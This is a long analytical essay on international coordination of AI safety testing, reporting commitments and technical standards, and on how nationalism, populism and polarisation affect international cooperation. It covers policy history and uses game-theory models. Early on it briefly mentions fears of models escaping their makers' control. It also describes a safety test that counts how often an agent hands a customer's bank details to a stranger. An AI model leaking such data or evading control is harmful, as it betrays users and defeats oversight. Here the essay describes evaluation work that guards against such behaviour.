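# International coordination on AI safety standards in periods of rising nationalism

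## What governments have tried to coordinate on AI safety

Governments have tried to test advanced AI models together, share information about risks and accidents, and agree on common methods for measuring and managing them. These efforts took their present form in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed a joint declaration there, as did the European Union.

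*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, places particular dangers at the "frontier" of AI, chiefly meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The category shifts as AI advances, so a model that belonged to it in 2023 no longer does. The governments worried about deliberate misuse and about models escaping their makers' control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called many of these risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of them. They promised much less on policy. Each country would write its own rules, and the signatories accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". No government agreed to limit anything, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

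### Shared testing

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Evaluators working for the European Commission and eight governments (Britain, France, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) have run one together. According to *International joint testing exercise*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute, they tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or an e-mail account to carry out multi-step tasks. The evaluators looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

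In a simple leak test, evaluators might put a customer's bank details among the files an agent can read, have a stranger ask for them by e-mail, and repeat this a few hundred times to count how often the agent hands them over. The resulting percentage depends on seemingly trivial choices, such as how much computing the model may use on each attempt, which tools it has, and whether a person or a second model decides what counts as a leak. Two institutes that choose differently can get different percentages from the same model without either making a mistake, so the participants set out to align their methods.

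Evaluators also need access to the models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so outside evaluators need the company's consent. Access granted before a model is released to the public is called pre-release access. The American government's institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through agreements with companies, which it reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). All five are American companies dealing with their own government. Access is harder for foreign institutes to get, and governments and companies argued over it in 2026.

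Evaluators partly agree on what to publish after a test. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, institutes from ten jurisdictions endorse reports that state the test's aim, describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and give the uncertainty of the result. They had not settled how much detail to withhold, since a full description of a test for dangerous cyber skills may teach those skills to people who would misuse them.

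Government-backed AI safety institutes do this work, although several now have other official names. Britain set up the first around the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it would test models "in partnership with countries around the world". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation between such bodies in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Six months later, in San Francisco, the institutes formed a standing group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) lists founding members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had signed at Bletchley but took part in neither the Seoul statement nor the Network.

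The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the main means of shared testing, in which institutes from several countries evaluate models jointly or exchange methods and results. Membership creates no legal duties. No institute has to accept another's findings, and none can compel a developer to open its models to the other institutes. The first joint effort was correspondingly modest. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a "proof-of-concept" that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led on a single model.

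Two years on, the Network still has the same ten members. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026 the members presented their first guide to good practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Although the United States is formally a member, no American institute appears among the participants in the agent exercise.

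### Reporting commitments

A reporting commitment is a promise to disclose risks, test results or incidents to other governments, an international body or the public. The best-known one came from companies. At the Seoul summit, sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, one of them Chinese, accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy texts. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and the steps the company would take as a model approached them, and to report publicly on how it was carrying this out. Details too sensitive for the public would go to "trusted actors", a phrase that covers the company's home government but does not explicitly mention foreign ones, so companies could keep their most sensitive reporting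 within their own countries.

The commitments are voluntary, and companies have kept them unevenly. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published none, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had issued different kinds of documents.

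At Seoul, the companies also said that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds came near, and that some of them had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and is hardly a neutral judge of the companies' motives, but the companies' frameworks are public, so anyone can compare the old versions with the new.

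Governments opened a second channel through the G7, the group of seven large advanced democracies. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, they began the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation based in Paris, to find ways of monitoring who applied the code. In response, the OECD opened the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025, through which organisations publish accounts of their own safety practices. Twenty-five had done so by early May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version and announced more than fifty pledges to use it. Political attention, however, has declined. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from their June meeting at Évian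 did not mention the process.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification or method, usually voluntary, that lets people compare products or test results, or make products work together. Most international standards come from bodies such as ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations rather than governments themselves. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Organisations don't have to follow it unless a law, regulator or customer requires it.

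Standards for frontier models are still at an early stage. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) made recommendations for risk-management standards that others had yet to write. In the United States, a task group in a consortium run by NIST, the federal standards agency, is working on a "zero draft" for AI testing and evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The Network's guide is less formal than a standard. It explains how to choose benchmarks, record the settings under which a model ran, score the answers, and elicit the model's best performance. If institutes and companies come to follow it, it will serve much of the purpose of a formal standard.

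The EU has found that late standards can delay laws. Its legislators wanted companies to show compliance with parts of the AI Act by following harmonised European standards, but the standards were not ready. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the late standards as one of the reasons.

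### Two attempts at binding law

Everything so far rests on goodwill. Two instruments from 2024 go further, and they have had very different fortunes.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the organisation's member states. The Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists twenty-one signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the organisation, so the convention still needs all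 three member-state ratifications. More than two years after the signing ceremony, it is not in force.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law across a large market and applies to foreign companies that sell there. It entered into force in August 2024, and the first duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), officials can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. They say they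 would rather talk to companies first. Even so, the EU can legally require access and disclosure that companies give the US government voluntarily.

No single body oversees international work on AI safety. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would be premature. It compares AI governance to the internet, where many overlapping networks let traffic go round a broken link. The comparison works well for exchanging methods and findings, but less well for setting limits on AI, because a limit does little if a major developer can avoid it.

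### Two kinds of problem

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes that difference more precisely. Suppose the institutes of countries A and B must each pick one of two formats for testing models. In each cell below, the first number is A's benefit and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for now.

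| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing a shared format for results is a coordination game. Two institutes can use each other's results, and avoid repeating the work, only if their formats match. Once both use the same format, either would hurt itself by switching alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement. The institutes still need a way to choose the format, and national interests can affect that choice because each side would rather keep the one it already uses. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, and the Network's guide builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. This is bargaining over which standard to share, and it presupposes that everyone wants a shared standard.

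Now suppose A and B have agreed that each will hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold until its developer has made it safe, even if that takes months.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it and taking the lead. If B drops it, A gets 1 by keeping it alone and 2 by joining the race. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill when they sign the agreement does not change it.

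In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that every such call depends on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first. Their conditional offers are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep going even if the others stopped. But a company that sincerely preferred joint restraint to winning the race, and feared only stopping alone, would make the same offer. The companies' behavior could distinguish the two cases only after all their rivals had stopped, which has not happened.

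A limit that would fail if governments chose only once can hold if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each side keeps the limit until the other breaches it, then abandons it for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the limit forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if *d* is at least one half. This calculation assumes that each side can see a breach when it happens, which is why arms-control negotiators spend so much time on verification.

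Politics can change these payoffs. Suppose each government cares about its lead as well as its own welfare, and so subtracts from its payoff a fraction *k* of the other side's. In the first game, a match is then worth 2 − 2*k*, which still beats a mismatch for any *k* below 1. In the second, the patience needed to sustain the limit rises from one half to (1 + 2*k*)/(2 + *k*). That is 0.8 when *k* is one half and 1 when *k* is 1, and no government values every future year as highly as the present one. In this model, a common test format should therefore survive much more rivalry than a limit that requires sacrifice. Reporting commitments probably fall somewhere between, since governments lose little by disclosing good news but more by revealing a weakness to a competitor.

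Nationalist politics seems likely to make these forms of cooperation harder by raising *k*. When a country's parties undo each other's agreements, its partners also have reason to lower *d*, because the next government may not honour the current one's promises. Neither effect has been established yet, and governments have sometimes signed serious limits with rivals they openly distrusted.

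## Nationalism, populism, polarisation and democratic backsliding

Nationalism, populism, polarisation and democratic backsliding are different things, though journalists and politicians often use the terms together and a single government can fit all four. Each gives a different reason to expect trouble for a joint AI test or a shared limit on AI.

### Definitions and measures

Nationalism is politics that puts the nation's sovereignty, status and advantage ahead of gains shared with other countries. In the model above, it raises *k*, the weight a government puts on its lead, and so threatens limits on AI more than it threatens common test formats. Researchers measure nationalism in two main ways. Some use party platforms, which parties write before they govern, as the Database of Political Institutions does to code governing and opposition parties. Others use V-Dem, an academic project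 that asks country experts how far a government justifies its rule in nationalist terms. Studies using the two methods have reached different conclusions about whether nationalism makes countries leave international organisations.

Populism sets a single "people" against an elite it considers corrupt, which often includes foreign and expert bodies. Researchers measure it by analysing leaders' speeches and party texts, or by asking experts to rate parties. While nationalists worry about what the other country gets from an agreement, populists worry about who runs it and may reject it even when their country as a whole would gain.

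Polarisation is a wide and hostile gap between a country's main parties, which tends to make each undo what the other did. Researchers measure the hostility by asking people how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one, and measure the gap by comparing what the parties or their supporters want. Polarisation makes the country's position swing from one government to the next, without making any particular government dislike cooperation. These swings give partners reason to lower *d*, the weight they put on future payoffs.

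Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government weakens elections, courts, the legislature, the press or the civil service. A common measure is V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers freedom of speech and association, the right to vote, the fairness of elections, and whether voters choose those who govern. Researchers commonly use a change of 0.1 to identify an episode of democratisation or its reverse, according to *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025). The index is narrower than the definition, so a government that purged its civil service but left elections alone might barely change its score, even though AI safety institutes depend on expert civil servants.

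It is unclear, even in theory, whether democratic backsliding makes international cooperation easier or harder. A leader who is not constrained by courts and a legislature can break a promise more easily, which should make partners wary. But such a leader can also sign an agreement that a legislature would have blocked, and may stay in office long enough to keep it.

### Three hard cases

China is nationalist without being polarised or backsliding. Its Communist Party appeals to national strength and past humiliation by foreign powers, but it faces no rival party at the polls, and China has no elected government that could weaken democracy from within. Nationalism alone need not keep a country out of international organisations. As Fairley and colleagues point out, China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and, with other autocracies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Its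 nationalism is probably a better guide to which forums it will favour for AI than to whether it will join any.

Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who returned as prime minister in 2010, combined nationalism, populism and democratic backsliding but stayed in the European Union. Some EU decisions, including most foreign policy, require unanimity, so a member government can block them while keeping its access to EU money. Hungary would have lost both its veto and that access by leaving. Counting only exits would therefore misclassify Orbán's Hungary as a fairly loyal member.

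The United States has two hostile parties, and its policy swings between them. It announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan in 1983, returned under George W. Bush in 2003, left again under Donald Trump in 2018 and returned under Joe Biden in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third exit, effective on 31 December 2026. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses this history to show that exits are often temporary.

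Polarisation fits recent US withdrawals and returns much better than earlier ones. The last three moves on UNESCO membership followed the party in power. In 2003, however, one Republican administration reversed another's decision to leave, after UNESCO had reformed and while Bush was seeking support for the Iraq war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, count seven US withdrawals under Democratic administrations and six under Republican ones between 1945 and 2022.

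### Why populists might resist international bodies

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism* (2020), Pevehouse worked out how he would expect populism to affect cooperation because he found no existing theory that explained this. He treats populism as a "thin" ideology that sets the people against the elite and leaves almost everything else open. Latin American populists of the 1970s, for instance, attacked a Western-backed economic system. Populism becomes nationalist when a leader's idea of "the people" includes only those within the country.

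International organisations get much of their influence from information. In experiments, an endorsement from an international body has made American and British voters more willing to support the use of force. Pevehouse expects populists to discount such endorsements because they come from an elite institution, even when they favour the populists' own country. Criticism from these bodies should work no better, and a populist leader might take pride in it. Populists would distrust an AI safety institute because it is a body of experts and, in every country but its own, also because it is foreign. A government that distrusts foreign experts may also share less information with them.

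Delegation is another obstacle, because a government that lets an international court or secretariat decide something gives up some freedom to choose its own policy. Political scientists call this a sovereignty cost. Populists believe foreign officials have no right to decide because they are not part of the people. The argument that populism impedes delegation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Pevehouse cites a survey experiment by Madsen and colleagues in five European countries, in which people objected more to the content of an international court's ruling than to its overruling a national court. If populist voters reason the same way, they might accept a foreign evaluator's verdict on an AI model, provided they agreed with it.

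Pevehouse also expects populists to assume that elites will keep the gains from any deal they negotiate. Populists may even give up a policy that would benefit them to deny elites those gains. Nationalists also worry about gains to foreigners. According to the theory he draws on, that worry does most harm to cooperation when one country can easily turn its gains into an advantage over another. Frontier AI seems to fit this condition unusually well, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

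Populists may still cooperate internationally, but Pevehouse expects them to prefer agreements between two countries, in which a leader keeps more control. He also warns that the causation may run the other way, because international institutions have provoked populist movements, most visibly in Europe. A country with many populists could then have many quarrels with international bodies that the populists did not start.

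### Criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit

In *Beyond Exit* (2024), Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum distinguish four ways a government can disengage from an international institution, and compare Orbán's governments with the first Trump administration. A 2026 brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas contains American examples of all four.

Governments can oppose an international institution through criticism, obstruction, extortion or exit. Trump criticized NATO as obsolete and its division of costs as unfair. The United States has obstructed institutions from within by paying UN dues late or not at all, and by blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Extortion attaches a threat to a demand. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and dropped the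 threat before the waiting period ended. The United States has also formally left UNESCO.

According to *Beyond Exit*, both governments used the first three often and exit only rarely, and moved between them as tactics required. Harsh rhetoric satisfied supporters who wanted a break with the institution, while staying a member preserved the practical benefits. But the comparison covers only populist governments, so it can't show whether they disengage more than others do. Any government with enough leverage might have done what Trump did to the postal union.

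Other research also finds a gap between what populists say and what they do. Voeten's *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* finds that populist leaders often don't carry out their threats to leave. The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* describes populists who attack organisations in public but work with them in private. Pasquettaz's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* recounts how Giorgia Meloni denounced the EU in opposition but spoke of partnership once she became Italy's prime minister.

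In *Neoclassical realist theory of populist foreign policy*, Meibauer (2025) tries to explain why the same government switches between confrontation and compromise. He thinks the main influence is the country's international position, because a government that is under serious threat or depends on other countries has less room to provoke them. How far populism overrides that pressure depends on how deeply the leader believes in it and how many checks on executive power the leader has removed. In his account, backsliding lets populist ideas reach foreign policy. He offers testable predictions but leaves most of the testing to others.

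For AI, non-cooperation by members that stay may matter more than exit. The Network has no binding votes, so a member could weaken it by sending no staff, sharing no results or refusing to agree on a text.

### Who leaves international organisations

For their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports, archives and other records for exits by 198 countries from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. They counted only formal organisations, which have at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. The Network is based on a mission statement rather than a treaty, so a country that left it would not appear in these data.

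The researchers found 488 exits from international organisations. In 101 of them, the other members suspended a country. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide, and that rate has not been rising. About 90% of threats to withdraw were not carried out, and about half of the countries that left came back.

Populism and nationalism had no systematic link to withdrawal from international organisations. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when they were losing power relative to other states. The researchers explain both results as bargaining. A country whose preferences differ from those of other members keeps losing arguments inside the organisation, so it has reason to threaten to leave. A country that is losing power has reason to make that threat soon, while the others still care whether it stays.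 The researchers' article for the political science website Good Authority, *Good to know: exiting an international organization*, adds that countries with populist leaders may complain more but don't leave at a higher rate.

Their earlier statistical test covered 1945 to 2014. It used a regression to estimate how various factors changed the odds that a country would announce its departure from a given organisation in a given year. They tried seven measures of nationalism, all based on party platforms. Each was associated with slightly more exits, but no association was statistically significant.

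The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the data contained only 188 withdrawals. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021) puts the total number of observations at up to about 420,000. Suppose, for illustration, that nationalist governments held a tenth of all memberships. If nationalism made no difference, they would account for about 19 of the 188 withdrawals. If it raised the yearly chance of leaving by 40%, they would account for about 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in nine, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below one in twenty.

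The result also depends on how nationalism is measured. Seung-Whan Choi, another political scientist, reran the analysis with V-Dem's expert ratings and found that nationalist governments did leave more often, though the effect of nationalism was statistically indistinguishable from that of diverging preferences. The original researchers objected that V-Dem's experts rate a government after the fact. An expert who has just watched a government quit an organisation may rate it as more nationalist because of the exit, so the rating can't cleanly explain the exit. This is a good objection, but party platforms can also mislead because, as Choi pointed out, a leader can be much more nationalist than the party's official text.

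The reasons governments give in public don't settle how much nationalism drives withdrawals. In the same earlier work, the researchers found references to nationalism in fewer than 3% of withdrawals. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas classed more than 90% of the justifications for American withdrawals and threats since 1919 as appeals to the national interest, mostly about cost, security or sovereignty. Every government claims to serve the national interest, so 90% is surely too high as an estimate of nationalism. However, an exit to protect sovereignty is nationalist by the definition used here, so 3% looks too low.

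Researchers also disagree about whether powerful organisations drive members away. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, used the same 188 withdrawals and found more exits where members could outvote one another or had handed tasks to independent officials. The effect was stronger among democracies, whose voters can punish a government for unpopular international decisions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, using data up to 2022, report no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. An international body that could demand access to AI models would be able to do much more than the Network does, but if Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, it would also have more trouble keeping its members.

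### Backsliding and membership

Fairley and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of backsliding itself. They compared each country with itself over time, from 1816 to 2023, controlling for regional trends. A rise of 0.1 on the democracy index was associated with about one additional membership. If the same relationship holds for declines, a fall large enough to count as an episode of backsliding would be associated with about one fewer membership. The average country had 68 memberships in 2023.

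Even this small association comes mostly from two periods. The researchers repeated the analysis for every eleven-year window and found a strong link just after the Second World War, when democratising states founded new organisations, and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, when new democracies joined existing ones. They found no consistent link after 2000, when backsliding became common. In most periods, changes in democracy also had little relation to whether states left organisations.

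The method treats a fall in democracy as having the opposite effect of an equal rise, so the results depend heavily on countries that were becoming more democratic. Backsliding may work differently and could, for example, leave a country's memberships intact while changing what its officials do at meetings, as in Hungary.

Backsliding is more clearly connected with suspension. Good Authority reports that almost 70% of the 101 suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities or large losses of democracy and human rights. Suspension can lead to withdrawal. After West African states suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from their regional bloc, the three left it and formed their own alliance. But soldiers had seized power in all three, so these are not cases of an elected government weakening democracy.

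### Public support for leaving

A leader might quit an international organisation because voters want to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this with four survey experiments in the United States. Just after the 2018 midterm elections, they told respondents about an unnamed economic organisation in which American efforts had fallen short. Among the 479 respondents whose answers they analysed, 42% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats wanted to leave it.

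Some respondents also read a sentence in which analysts blamed the organisation for reducing national security, worsening the effects of globalisation or costing too much. Support for leaving was 25% among those who read this criticism and 12% among those who did not. The difference is limited evidence for the power of nationalism, because someone with no nationalist feeling might also want to leave an organisation that cost too much.

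In 2020 the researchers tried to separate the two. A fictional presidential candidate boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Some respondents read that these bodies did not advance American interests, and others read only that the bodies' headquarters needed to move. The appeal to national interests raised approval of the policy by about 6%, but its effect was statistically significantly larger than that of the headquarters remark on only one of four questions, so voters may respond partly to hearing any reason.

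In the remaining two experiments, 1,824 people chose between invented candidates whose policies and personal details varied at random. Candidates who promised to leave imperfect organisations gained about 5 points among Republicans but lost 6 to 10 among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. Overall, 65% of respondents preferred to stay in such organisations. A Republican politician could therefore please the party's own voters by leaving, but would risk losing support among Democrats and independents.

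Leaders also shape what their voters want. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), Arias and Bassan-Nygate report that Republican support for the Paris climate agreement was 9.3 points lower in a survey taken after Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave it again than in one taken before. Other events in those weeks could have contributed to the drop, but in a randomised part of the study, people who read that withdrawal was likely also became less supportive. Opinion polls taken after an exit are therefore poor evidence that public opinion caused it.

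### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Trump announced on the first day of his second term that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and it formally left on 22 January 2026. By February 2025 he had also ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies.

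Only six of the 66 are formal organisations by the definition above, as Good Authority explains. Most of the rest are forums, funds, coalitions and parts of the UN. A few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. Six withdrawals would still be a sharp break with the past, as the United States had withdrawn from 18 formal organisations in its history, and never from more than two in one year.

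The list of targets includes the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. It leaves out the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. The United States kept its seat where it dominates, as a government seeking national advantage would. If it had cared only about sovereignty, it would have started with the bodies that have most power over it. But a government with no nationalist ideas could make the same choice, so the list does not show that nationalism was the cause.

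Trump's first administration announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, but only his second administration left. Trump was about as populist in 2017 as in 2025, so populism alone cannot explain the difference. Under Meibauer's theory, the explanation would be weaker checks on the president. Timing may also have mattered. The first announcement came in 2020, too late for the notice period to end before Biden took office and cancelled the withdrawal. The second came on the first day of a four-year term.

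Pasquettaz argues that Trump, unlike other populists, now wants to leave international organisations for the sake of leaving. If so, the bargaining theory explains his withdrawals poorly, because an organisation cannot win back a member that has no demands. The theory would gain support if the administration rejoined some of these bodies in exchange for reforms. It is too early to tell whether it will, and a return under a different president would support the polarisation account just as well.

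### Nationalism or diverging interests?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that countries leave international organisations chiefly because they want different things from the other members, and that nationalism is only one of many sources of dissatisfaction. This is the most serious objection to blaming nationalism for failed cooperation. American and Chinese governments would have reasons to disagree about AI whatever their politics, because each country's companies and armed forces gain from being ahead.

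But nationalism can itself cause preferences to diverge. Researchers commonly infer what a government wants from its votes at the UN. If voters elect a nationalist who changes those votes and then quits an organisation, a regression that includes both factors may attribute the exit to diverging preferences, even though nationalism produced the divergence. This can't fully explain why nationalism was not statistically significant, because it also fell short of significance in the test with domestic factors alone. Still, a strong result for diverging preferences is not by itself evidence against nationalism as a cause.

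The American reversals are a simpler example of the same point. The United States changed its policy on the World Health Organization on 20 January 2025, the day its government changed, although its economic and military interests in global health were the same as the day before. The "preferences" that matter for exit include those of whoever holds office, so a change of government can create a divergence that could not be predicted from geography and trade.

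Divergence also predicts far too many exits, since countries at odds with their fellow members nearly always stay, as Weyrauch observes. He suggests that domestic politics determines which of them leave. For example, a coalition partner may veto an exit, but a small extreme party can also push its partners into leaving, so he leaves open whether coalitions make exit more or less likely overall.

Nationalist governments and failed cooperation could be correlated because nationalism causes the failure, because a dispute brings nationalists to power, or because an economic shock or a rising rival causes both. Comparing the same country before and after a change of government rules out some of these explanations, but the same shock may have led voters to change the government. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing what governments did about AI testing and reporting after many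 close elections, which nationalists won or lost almost by chance. Governments began this work only in 2023, so there have been too few such elections to make this comparison.

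## Agreeing on one technical standard

In the earlier example, both institutes gained equally from a shared test format, whichever format they chose. Technical standards rarely benefit countries so equally. The country whose design becomes the standard can keep making what it already makes, while the others redesign products, retrain staff or pay for patents. Governments and companies may therefore fight over a standard even when it would leave all of them better off.

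### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Some standards win in the market, as Microsoft Windows did, and others spread because a regulator controls a market that companies want to sell in. But most international product standards come from ISO and IEC committees, about 80% according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010).

A standard starts as a proposal to one of these committees. According to ISO, a majority of the countries taking part in the committee must approve it, and at least five must support it actively and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft. Its experts serve as individuals rather than national delegates, but most work in industry, and their employers pay for them to take part. Under ISO's 2020 guide, the committee can then collect comments from its national members and revise the draft until they reach consensus, or skip this step. Every full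 member of ISO can then comment and vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. ISO holds a final yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds before it publishes the standard.

Although these standards are voluntary, the World Trade Organization requires its members to base technical rules on them whenever possible, so they often become a condition of selling in a country.

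Each country has one vote, whatever its size. Suppose 30 countries take part in a committee and 60 vote in total. A draft standard would fail if 11 of the 30 or 16 of the 60 voted against it, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. The EU's 27 members could if they voted together.

Voting comes late, however, after the working group has settled the scope and main principles of a standard, and the rules don't let anyone reopen those questions unless the whole draft fails. Objections also need technical reasons. ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and Büthe and Mattli report that committees have overruled objections that had no technical basis. A government that waits until the vote to oppose a rival's design has already missed most of its chances to change it.

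### Unequal gains

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined how states made rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of other countries. He concluded that they mostly disagreed about how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that national power decided the result. He described this as choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no country can gain more unless another gains less. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could set the rules alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They created none for broadcasting or satellite observation, where power was very unequal and they disagreed on basic principles.

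Nationalism makes these disputes harder to settle. Suppose A's standard would give A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 2, and both gain nothing without an agreement. If B's government cares only about its own country's gain, it accepts. Now suppose it subtracts a fraction *w* of A's gain from its own, where *w* is the weight called *k* in the earlier games but now applies only to B. B then values the agreement at 2 − 3*w* and refuses if this is negative, which happens when *w* exceeds 2/3. If A would gain 4 and B would gain 1 instead, B values the agreement at 1 − 4*w* and refuses when *w* exceeds 1/4.

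| A's gain | B's gain | B refuses once *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The total gain is 5 in every row, but B judges each standard by the ratio of B's gain to A's. A mildly nationalist government may therefore reject a very lopsided standard, while a strongly nationalist one accepts an even-handed standard. This makes a refusal alone weak evidence of how nationalist a government is.

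Two nationalist governments can fail to agree even when each has a workable standard to offer. Suppose B's standard would reverse the gains, giving 2 to A and 3 to B, and both governments have a *w* of 0.7. Each values the other's standard at 2 − 2.1, or −0.1, and its own at 3 − 1.4, or 1.6. Both hold out for their own standard, and neither gains anything.

A can sometimes win B's consent by giving up part of its gain. If A gains 4, B gains 1 and *w* is one half, A must transfer two-thirds of a unit to B. A then has 3⅓ and B has 1⅔, which is just enough for B to accept. In a standards committee, A might offer B cheap patent licences, give it more time to switch over, or include part of its design in the standard.

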